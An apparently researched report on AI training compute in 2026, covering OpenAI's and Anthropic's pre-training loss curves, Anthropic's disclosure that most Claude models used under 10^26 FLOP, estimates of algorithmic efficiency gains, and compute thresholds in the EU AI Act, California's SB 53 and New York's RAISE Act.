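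OpenAI has given no figure for GPT-5.5's training compute, and the model's similarity to GPT-4.5 is one of the few public clues. With GPT-4.5's methods and the same balance of model size and training text, GPT-5.5 would have needed about the same compute, a few times 10^26 FLOP. Better methods would have reduced that. But OpenAI may also have trained a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, which would have raised it. The true figure could be well above or below GPT-4.5's.

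Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, excluding an internal OpenAI model that also appears on the chart. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

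The choice of period also matters. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, less than twice METR's estimate for the years before the break. The record could therefore as easily show a long pause followed by catching up as a lasting change of speed.

### Scale or better methods?

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, argues that catching up is the explanation METR should have started from. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI had solved its pre-training problems by then, it could have applied all those improvements together and put its unused compute into several larger runs in quick succession. Outside estimates give three to four months for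 the largest runs, so there was enough time between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

This account is plausible, and gw presents it as the default hypothesis. Outsiders would need each model's pre-training compute to separate its two causes, accumulated research and more compute, but OpenAI did not publish those figures with the losses.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers:

1. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, and its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's.
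2. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is 18 to 90 times GPT-4o's. If each tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.028, that is worth 0.035 to 0.055.
3. METR's fitted line fell by about 0.085 between the break in February and GPT-6 Astra's release.

Compute would then explain about 40–65% of the fall. If half of GPT-6 Astra's compute went into reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect the base model's loss, the range drops to about 30–55%. The calculation extrapolates from one pair of models to a larger increase in compute, assumes GPT-4o used as much compute as GPT-4, and uses an outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It suggests that compute alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but it can't show whether compute or better methods contributed more.

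Forecasts depend heavily on why the loss has fallen faster since February 2026. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and considers another burst of pre-training advances conceivable as soon as 2027. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the pace since February, but would take almost three years at the earlier pace. The pace should slow if OpenAI has used up a backlog of research. If the faster pace came mostly from compute, OpenAI can sustain it only by multiplying its training budget again.

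### Could the break be an artefact?

The break might also be partly due to how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI used a small test set, which makes each value less precise, but it tested every model on the same code, so some of the error should cancel out in comparisons between them.

The tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o came too early to cause a fall in 2026. But if OpenAI did not correct for the change, it could make the years before the break look too flat and the multiple of seven too high. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have a related effect, because they add three points to the flat stretch but were built on similar bases and may represent little new pre-training.

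The choice of test text matters too. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it improves less elsewhere. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. Part of the fall could therefore be specific to programming.

Ord has raised the broader worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. The best evidence against it came on 4 December, when Anthropic published its own loss curve. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than in OpenAI's data, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. But a quirk of OpenAI's test set could not have produced a speed-up in Anthropic's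 data, so at least some of the acceleration is probably real.

### No matching break in the capability indices

According to METR, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026, although capability should arguably have sped up if base models improved so quickly. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ both in how good the base model is and in how well they use additional output tokens. Both indices let models write at length, so a model can score higher by improving in either way.

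On this view, OpenAI improved its models' use of long reasoning in 2024 and 2025 while the base models did not improve, and the base models contributed more in 2026. Total progress could look steady while its source changed. This fits o3, whose loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-6 Astra's shorter answers are also consistent with a stronger base model. But METR calls this explanation only a possible one, and its notes get less review than its research reports.

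It is also too early to conclude that the indices will show no break. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra had about two months earlier. At the usual pace, that gain would have taken nearly seven months. But one model can't establish a new trend, and we can't tell from its score whether pre-training was responsible.

### Loss as a rival to compute

Pachocki prefers loss because he sees pre-training as the source of a model's intelligence and the other methods mainly as ways of using that intelligence. He wants AI companies to compare losses and base shared safety standards on them. Loss also reflects better data, architecture and algorithms, which a compute figure leaves out. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers loss a much better measure than compute because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

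Kaplan finds loss an insufficient measure of capability because large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models while hardly changing their loss. OpenAI reports that letting a model write out its reasoning doesn't lower its loss either, although it can greatly improve the model's score in mathematics. Forecasting from loss therefore avoids some of the errors of forecasting from compute, such as those about Gopher and Chinchilla, but still wrongly ranks GPT-4.5 above o3.

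Companies could also manipulate a model's pre-training loss if a limit depended on it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. When the test text contains a Z, the model gives the correct token a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's average loss is infinite too. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a new tokenizer or a different training objective could distort the loss less obviously, and a company might have good reasons to adopt either.

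Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as one part of a slowdown, but they are more concerned that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human researchers. In that case, the most important advances could happen without any change in loss.

For outsiders, the main advantage of loss may be that a developer can measure it as soon as pre-training ends, before post-training and release. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so readers learned of an improvement before they could use the model, but they could not tell from the loss what the model would be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

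## Claude models of 2026 trained with less compute than outsiders assumed

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's work on safe scaling, said that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at most about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Outsiders who overestimated Anthropic's compute would therefore also have underestimated how much its methods had improved.

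### What McCandlish said

According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic said it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less. These models include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", so they are not just Anthropic's small, cheap ones. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

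McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people expect. He also thought progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He still called compute an important foundation for AI development. He accepted that disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep secret, partly because it bears on regulation, where Anthropic wants a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

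backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the limit includes post-training. This makes the statement much stronger. Reinforcement learning may have made up half of Grok 4's training compute, and if the same were true of a Claude model, a limit on pre-training alone would have allowed a total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for any of them. The claim covered only "most" models, so there could be several exceptions, and Claude Mythos is probably one. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute on LessWrong, thinks the Fable models and Opus 5.5 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP too. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, used less.

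It is also unclear how Anthropic counts operations. An 8-bit operation might count the same as a 16-bit one, or as half of one. When a new version continues the training of an older one, which Nesov thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI often do, the total could cover all of the training or only the latest addition. Nesov also suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from a Mythos model through distillation. If so, including the Mythos model's training compute could take the total for Opus 4.8 well past 10^26 FLOP.

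### Where an outside estimate went wrong

Few outsiders had published a figure that McCandlish's statement could contradict, since, as Ritchie found, almost none of the past year's leading models had even a crude estimate. Epoch AI had already put an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov had gone higher for its successors and guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov went back over the assumptions in a reply to backslashN and suggested new ones:

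| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Size of cluster, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |

The 6ND rule turns the first two rows into training compute:

Earlier: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

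Revised: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Half of the fourfold reduction comes from the smaller model and half from the lower ratio of tokens to parameters. Model size has such a large effect because, at a fixed ratio, a larger model also trains on more tokens.

Nesov had tied the model's size to the profit Anthropic makes from serving it. In simplified form, the reasoning starts from the price of a token and subtracts an assumed profit margin, which leaves the cost of generating the token. Generating it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so

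active parameters = cost per token × peak chip speed × utilisation / (2 × chip cost per second)

The estimated size is proportional to the assumed utilisation. If the estimate assumes the chips reach 60% of their peak speed and they reach only 30%, the real model is half the estimated size, and its training compute is a quarter of the estimate. Utilisation is especially hard to guess for text generation because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

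Compute estimates based on chip counts depend on the number format used in training. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation does 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit format and half that in 16-bit. With 25,000 chips and 16-bit numbers, the total is 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the revised figure above. Nesov had expected 8-bit training partly because Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, compared with twice as fast for older chips.

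Even when a model's training budget is known, reasonable assumptions can give very different estimates of its training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a "few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $40 million, at $4 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation in 16-bit format, the training compute was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it means $80 million, at $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation in 8-bit format, the compute was 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times as much.

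Nesov's revised numbers give a total below 10^26 FLOP, but we can't tell from McCandlish's statement whether they are correct. For example, a model with 370 billion active parameters would also come in below that threshold at the original 120 tokens per parameter. It is also uncertain whether McCandlish was referring to the Opus 4 models.

An error of a factor of four is ordinary for such estimates and would fall well within the factor of ten that Epoch AI allows for those it grades as "likely". The more serious problem is that outsiders seem to have erred in the same direction, so averaging their estimates would not have helped. Nesov has also lowered a forecast for a larger model from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit format to about 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit. Anthropic has delayed that model's pre-training until January 2027.

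### Effective compute

Researchers use effective compute to put models from different years on one scale. It is the training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year:

effective compute = C × g^(years since the reference year)

where g is the yearly gain. If g is 3, developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same level of capability. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 then has an effective compute, in 2023 terms, of

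(8 × 10^25) × 3^3 = 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP

Matching this model with 2023 methods would have taken about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so this model would have used four times GPT-4's actual compute and about 100 times its effective compute. People had expected a hundredfold increase from a new generation, but most of this one would have come from better methods.

Overestimating a model's compute makes those methods look less important. Suppose an analyst compares GPT-4 with a Claude model three years newer, assumes the newer one was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and concludes that methods improved threefold a year. If it was trained with a quarter of that, better methods must also account for the other factor of four. The yearly gain would then be 3 × 4^(1/3), or about 4.8-fold.

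### How fast methods improve

Estimates of g differ widely, partly because researchers have measured it in very different ways. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took a loss formula like Chinchilla's and let every parameter and every token count for more as the years passed:

L = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is time in years, and a and b are the rates at which developers learned to make better use of parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year.

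Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate's main weakness is that compute and methods improved together over the period.

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem with experiments. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the compute of frontier models. The innovations they could account for raised efficiency 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2-fold a year. Innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only about 2.6 over the whole period, or 9% a year.

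A scaling law shows the difference between the two kinds of improvement. In the formula loss = floor + k / C^a, where C is training compute, some innovations lower k, which saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Others raise the exponent a, which saves a larger fraction at larger scales. An innovation of the second kind might double efficiency at 10^20 FLOP, with the benefit doubling again for every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^26 FLOP, it would make training 128 times as efficient. A frontier developer could save almost all of its compute this way, though a university group might hardly notice the improvement.

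Some of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from larger training runs, and the contrast between algorithms and compute is less sharp than McCandlish's statement suggests. But larger runs probably can't explain most of the recent progress in Claude models that stayed below 10^26 FLOP, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably already within a small factor of that limit in early 2025.

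Ho and colleagues used their capability scale for a third estimate. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return on compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. Their comparisons within three generations of Llama gave an average k of 0.168. They then calculated b for other models by subtracting the part of each model's capability that compute explained. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

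By this estimate, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed fixed, a little over half of the frontier's actual pace of 0.55. The range for the yearly gain in efficiency is wide, from 1 to 50 times, because the calculation divides by k inside an exponent, so small errors in k have large effects. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of about 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20 times. Each value of k comes from four models. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

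They also tried following the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, which gave a factor of 9 per year, with a range of 3 to 40. Both versions assume that k is the same at every scale, which doesn't fit well with Gundlach and colleagues' findings.

The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference to the worked example:

| Estimate of the yearly gain | Gain per year | Effective compute of 8 × 10^25 FLOP after three years |
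| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | 2.2 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 1.6 × 10^27 (4.6 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^28) |
| Rosetta Stone, most capable models | 6 (1–50) | 1.7 × 10^28 (8 × 10^25 to 1 × 10^31) |
| Rosetta Stone, most efficient models | 9 (3–40) | 6 × 10^28 (2 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^30) |

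Threefold growth a year is a reasonable middle value, but the resulting 2 × 10^27 is only an estimate, and the data behind all five rows end before 2026.

Estimates based on loss also leave out most of what developers gain after pre-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that when base models had the same loss, the scores of open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35–75%. The result hardly changed when loss was measured on code, web text or other data. About half of the progress in these models therefore seems to have come from post-training and longer reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of closed models such as Claude.

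### Reactions to the disclosure

Much of the early reaction was about whether governments could still control AI by monitoring large clusters. The commenter backslashN called the news "really bad" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter in the thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

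The arithmetic partly supports this worry. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, about 33,000 H100s can do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Over a year, the same computation would need only 8,000, a small fraction of the number at the largest sites.

Nesov replied that the relevant figure is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities, which may be higher. Suppose Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the pre-training methods that became available in 2026 are three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Both the 3 × 10^26 figure and the threefold gain are guesses. Any reassurance would also be temporary, because if methods kept improving threefold a year, matching Fable 5 would take about 10^25 FLOP two years later.

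### The compute behind better algorithms

McCandlish expects AI to speed up research on algorithms even without much larger training runs. Tadepalli modelled a strong version of this idea, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. For this to happen, AI must take over research tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double the efficiency of AI systems, which here mostly means the cost of running them at a given level of performance. The central estimate is 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort, just above the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

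That model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, and so does the training compute figure for a released model. The main objection to McCandlish's view is that finding better algorithms takes this experimental compute.

Anthropic's spending shows how large this hidden part could be. Its IPO filing reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. Half of Anthropic's six-month bill would pay for more than 30 such runs. Anthropic also uses other chips at other prices, but under any plausible correction for this, the final run of a model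 trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would still not be a large part of the total. This fits the small share of research compute that final runs took at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies the objection to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. But if AI tools make researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

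software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, because the additional ideas have to wait for chips. Doubling both speeds it up by a factor of 2. When the two grow together, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

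The argument infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so it depends on how closely the company followed them. Spending figures make it plausible that it did, since Josh You estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. By Greenblatt's formula, four times the research compute would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.87, close to the 1.9 that METR found. But Anthropic's compute had also been growing before the acceleration began, which weakens this match as evidence. How to divide the credit between compute and AI assistance is also partly a matter of convention if Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test.

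A company's total compute may therefore still be a useful indicator. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, while OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for the year. A forecaster comparing those totals would have expected the companies' best models to be fairly close in capability, as they were. Comparing only the compute used to train each model would have suggested that OpenAI was far ahead, since GPT-6 Astra took about 9 × 10^26 FLOP and most Claude models took less than 10^26.

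Meta had weaker models than OpenAI despite owning more computing power, though Meta's social networks used about half of that power. A comparison of two companies is also little evidence for a general rule.

Total spending also tends to become public late. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 reached the press at the end of October, after the company had released several models developed with that compute. Contracts for future capacity become public earlier. The same filing describes about $800 billion of them, but not how Anthropic will use the chips.

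## Laws that use training compute as a threshold

McCandlish's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP has legal consequences, because California's AI safety law applies only to models above that threshold. Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, on the assumption that the most dangerous models will be among those trained with the most compute. The European Union's lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, has covered nearly all the leading models with a public compute estimate. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed several of the best, including GPT-5.

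### The lines and the counting rules

| Law | Line | What counts | Main duties above the line | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | pre-training and post-training | notify the government, report on security, share safety test results | issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | in force |
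| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | the original run and all later training | publish a transparency report; large companies must also publish a safety framework | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | training operations | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | takes effect January 2027 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though the company can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model on other grounds, and Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that these include benchmark results. A developer that distils a model to stay under the threshold may therefore still have it classified as a systemic risk.

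SB 53 bases a developer's obligations on both training compute and revenue. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains in its analysis that a developer that crosses only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks as well, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with the laws in New York and Illinois, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

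The laws differ in what they count. The EU AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the US order left out. Including it would add about 25% to the total for Microsoft's phi-4. But Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff note in a joint article that current rules typically ignore the compute used to train a teacher model, and that counting it would have multiplied phi-4's total by at least 13.

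Number format can also determine whether a model is covered. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without adjusting for precision, according to the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A cluster of 25,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation does 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit format, below California's threshold, and 1.5 × 10^26 in 8-bit format, above it.

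Compute thresholds can also determine who is responsible for a modified model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3's base model into R1 added only about a fifth to its compute, so a different company could have done it without becoming a provider under the guidelines. California's rule is even looser, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

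### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for these laws. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Risk estimates and capability tests would be better proxies, but they are much harder to obtain, and a regulator first needs to know which models to examine.

Training compute is useful as a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins and calculate it before release. A company that supplies the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler think the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute will generally get a less capable model.

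In their scheme, crossing the compute threshold should lead to notification, tests and risk assessments, and the results should determine which safeguards a company needs. They found that the US order and the EU AI Act mostly worked this way. Such a threshold doesn't have to rank models correctly. It can include some harmless models, as long as it rarely misses a dangerous one.

Their recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute has aged badly. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But they argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that developers fine-tune the same model too often to remeasure it each time, and that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The largest share they knew of for a language model was about 14%. A year later, reinforcement learning,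 which a pre-training count leaves out, may have made up half of Grok 4's training compute.

### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that policymakers who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. The second objection is harder to answer, because even OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's abilities only where smaller models already showed some sign of them. A legislator who sets a threshold at 10^26 operations has no comparable evidence that dangerous abilities begin there.

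Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops AI models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on the essay, adds that thresholds could divert safety work from present-day harms. It recommends thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misdescribes the laws, which use compute to select models for scrutiny, not to measure their risk. This answers the objection that compute is imprecise, but not the objection that a fixed threshold may soon select the wrong models.

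By 2025, new training methods had made compute thresholds less reliable in practice. According to the joint article from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers have since made large gains through reasoning training and distillation, and a model's own compute total reflects these gains poorly. The compute used by some newer methods is also hard to count. For example, Moonshot used models to generate entire training environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and grading rules.

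The article argues that lowering the threshold from time to time is no longer enough, because nobody knows how much each kind of compute contributes to capability or how the kinds interact. Legislators could have relied on such adjustments if the only change had been more efficient pre-training. Google is subject to these laws and has an interest in the outcome, but the argument fits the evidence from o1 and phi-4. According to the article, compute is still useful for selecting models for closer examination.

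*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing regimes and found that all of them set their thresholds on training compute and none imposes duties tied to inference. A user can therefore make a model more capable by giving it more time, more attempts or better tools, without changing its legal status.

It is also uncertain how well anyone can verify the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect whether a company has split a training run across reporting boundaries. Chip suppliers could in principle provide such checks, as Heim and Koessler propose, but a company that owns its chips has no outside supplier to provide them.

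### Which models the lines caught

These are the outside estimates for some prominent models, compared with the two main lines:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 FLOP | no | no | – |
| o3 | less than 6 × 10^25 FLOP | probably | no | 147 |
| GPT-5 | about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | yes | no | 150 |
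| GPT-4.5 | 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 FLOP | yes | yes | 138 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | yes | yes | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 9 × 10^26 FLOP | yes | yes | 166 |

A threshold of 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3 and GPT-5, which were both more capable. Compute can also misrank models by risk. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's risk from acting autonomously as low, although it had rated o3-mini, a small model that probably took much less compute, as medium. Heim and Koessler's defence, that a first filter is allowed to catch too much, justifies the needless inclusion of GPT-4.5 but not the omission of GPT-5, which overtook Grok 4 as the leading model.

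Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair description of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it stopped being true with the reasoning models, and McCandlish's statement suggests that it was also often untrue in 2026.

SB 53 covers OpenAI as a company because GPT-4.5 very likely crossed the compute threshold, but the law's definition of a frontier model would still exclude GPT-5. The definition may also exclude many Claude models. However, California counts the compute from every stage of a model's training. If Anthropic builds each version by training the previous one further, and McCandlish's figures cover only the latest stage, some of those models could be above the threshold.

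The EU's threshold has a better record of covering leading models, but it also covers several that are now far behind, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Its clearest miss is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1 in mathematics with training compute well under half the threshold. A threshold low enough to include R1 would also include Falcon 180B, a much weaker model trained with nearly the same compute.

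Models with similar capabilities can also differ in how dangerous they are. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models fall below California's compute threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or to talk out of their safety rules than comparable American models. This difference could not have been predicted from compute, because it depends on the safeguards a developer adds. The California Legislature included a finding in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

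### How many models will cross

A fixed line covers more models each year as training runs grow. The first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, 16 months after the US order set its line there. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would follow, under three scenarios for investment and the number of developers:

| Scenario | Above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
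| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median scenario implies about 120 models above 10^26 by then, if growth is steady between its two published figures. In both forecasts, the number of models added each year keeps rising.

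The median scenario may have been too high for 2026. It assumes that the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which implies a sixfold increase between Grok 4 in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the largest public estimate less than doubled in that time. This is weak evidence, because developers may have trained larger models without anyone publishing an estimate, but it fits McCandlish's claim that outsiders had assumed too much compute.

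These projections also count a base model and all its post-trained versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a single entry. A regulator reviewing each version separately would have many more cases. There would be fewer companies than models, since most large developers release several.

### Lowering or moving the line

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that laws cover models trained by large developers with at least 10^25 FLOP. On current estimates, that threshold would have covered o3 and GPT-5, and it would presumably cover most of Anthropic's own leading models. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which cost around $14 million at $2 an hour. Many companies can afford that, so without the restriction to large developers, a threshold this low would impose costs on start-ups whose models are unlikely to be the most dangerous.

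Whether a line should fall or rise over time depends on its purpose. Suppose legislators chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023 because they feared what a model trained with that much compute could do. If methods have become three times as efficient each year, developers could reach the same capability in 2026 with

10^26 / 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

A run of that size costs about $5 million. If legislators had instead wanted to monitor only the most advanced models, and had set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, it would now be 9 × 10^25 FLOP, about 24 times higher, based on the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Heim and Koessler recognise both pressures and conclude that it isn't obvious which way the threshold should move.

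The falling threshold would cover a rapidly growing number of developers. The rising threshold would keep the workload manageable, since in Epoch AI's median scenario only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. But it would release models from oversight whenever a competitor trained something larger, even though the older models would be no less dangerous. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies now rarely publish.

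Laws that use compute thresholds also need a way to update them. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds and combined them with the cost of training. An agency can act faster than a legislature, but developers are then less certain which rules will apply to a model they are planning.

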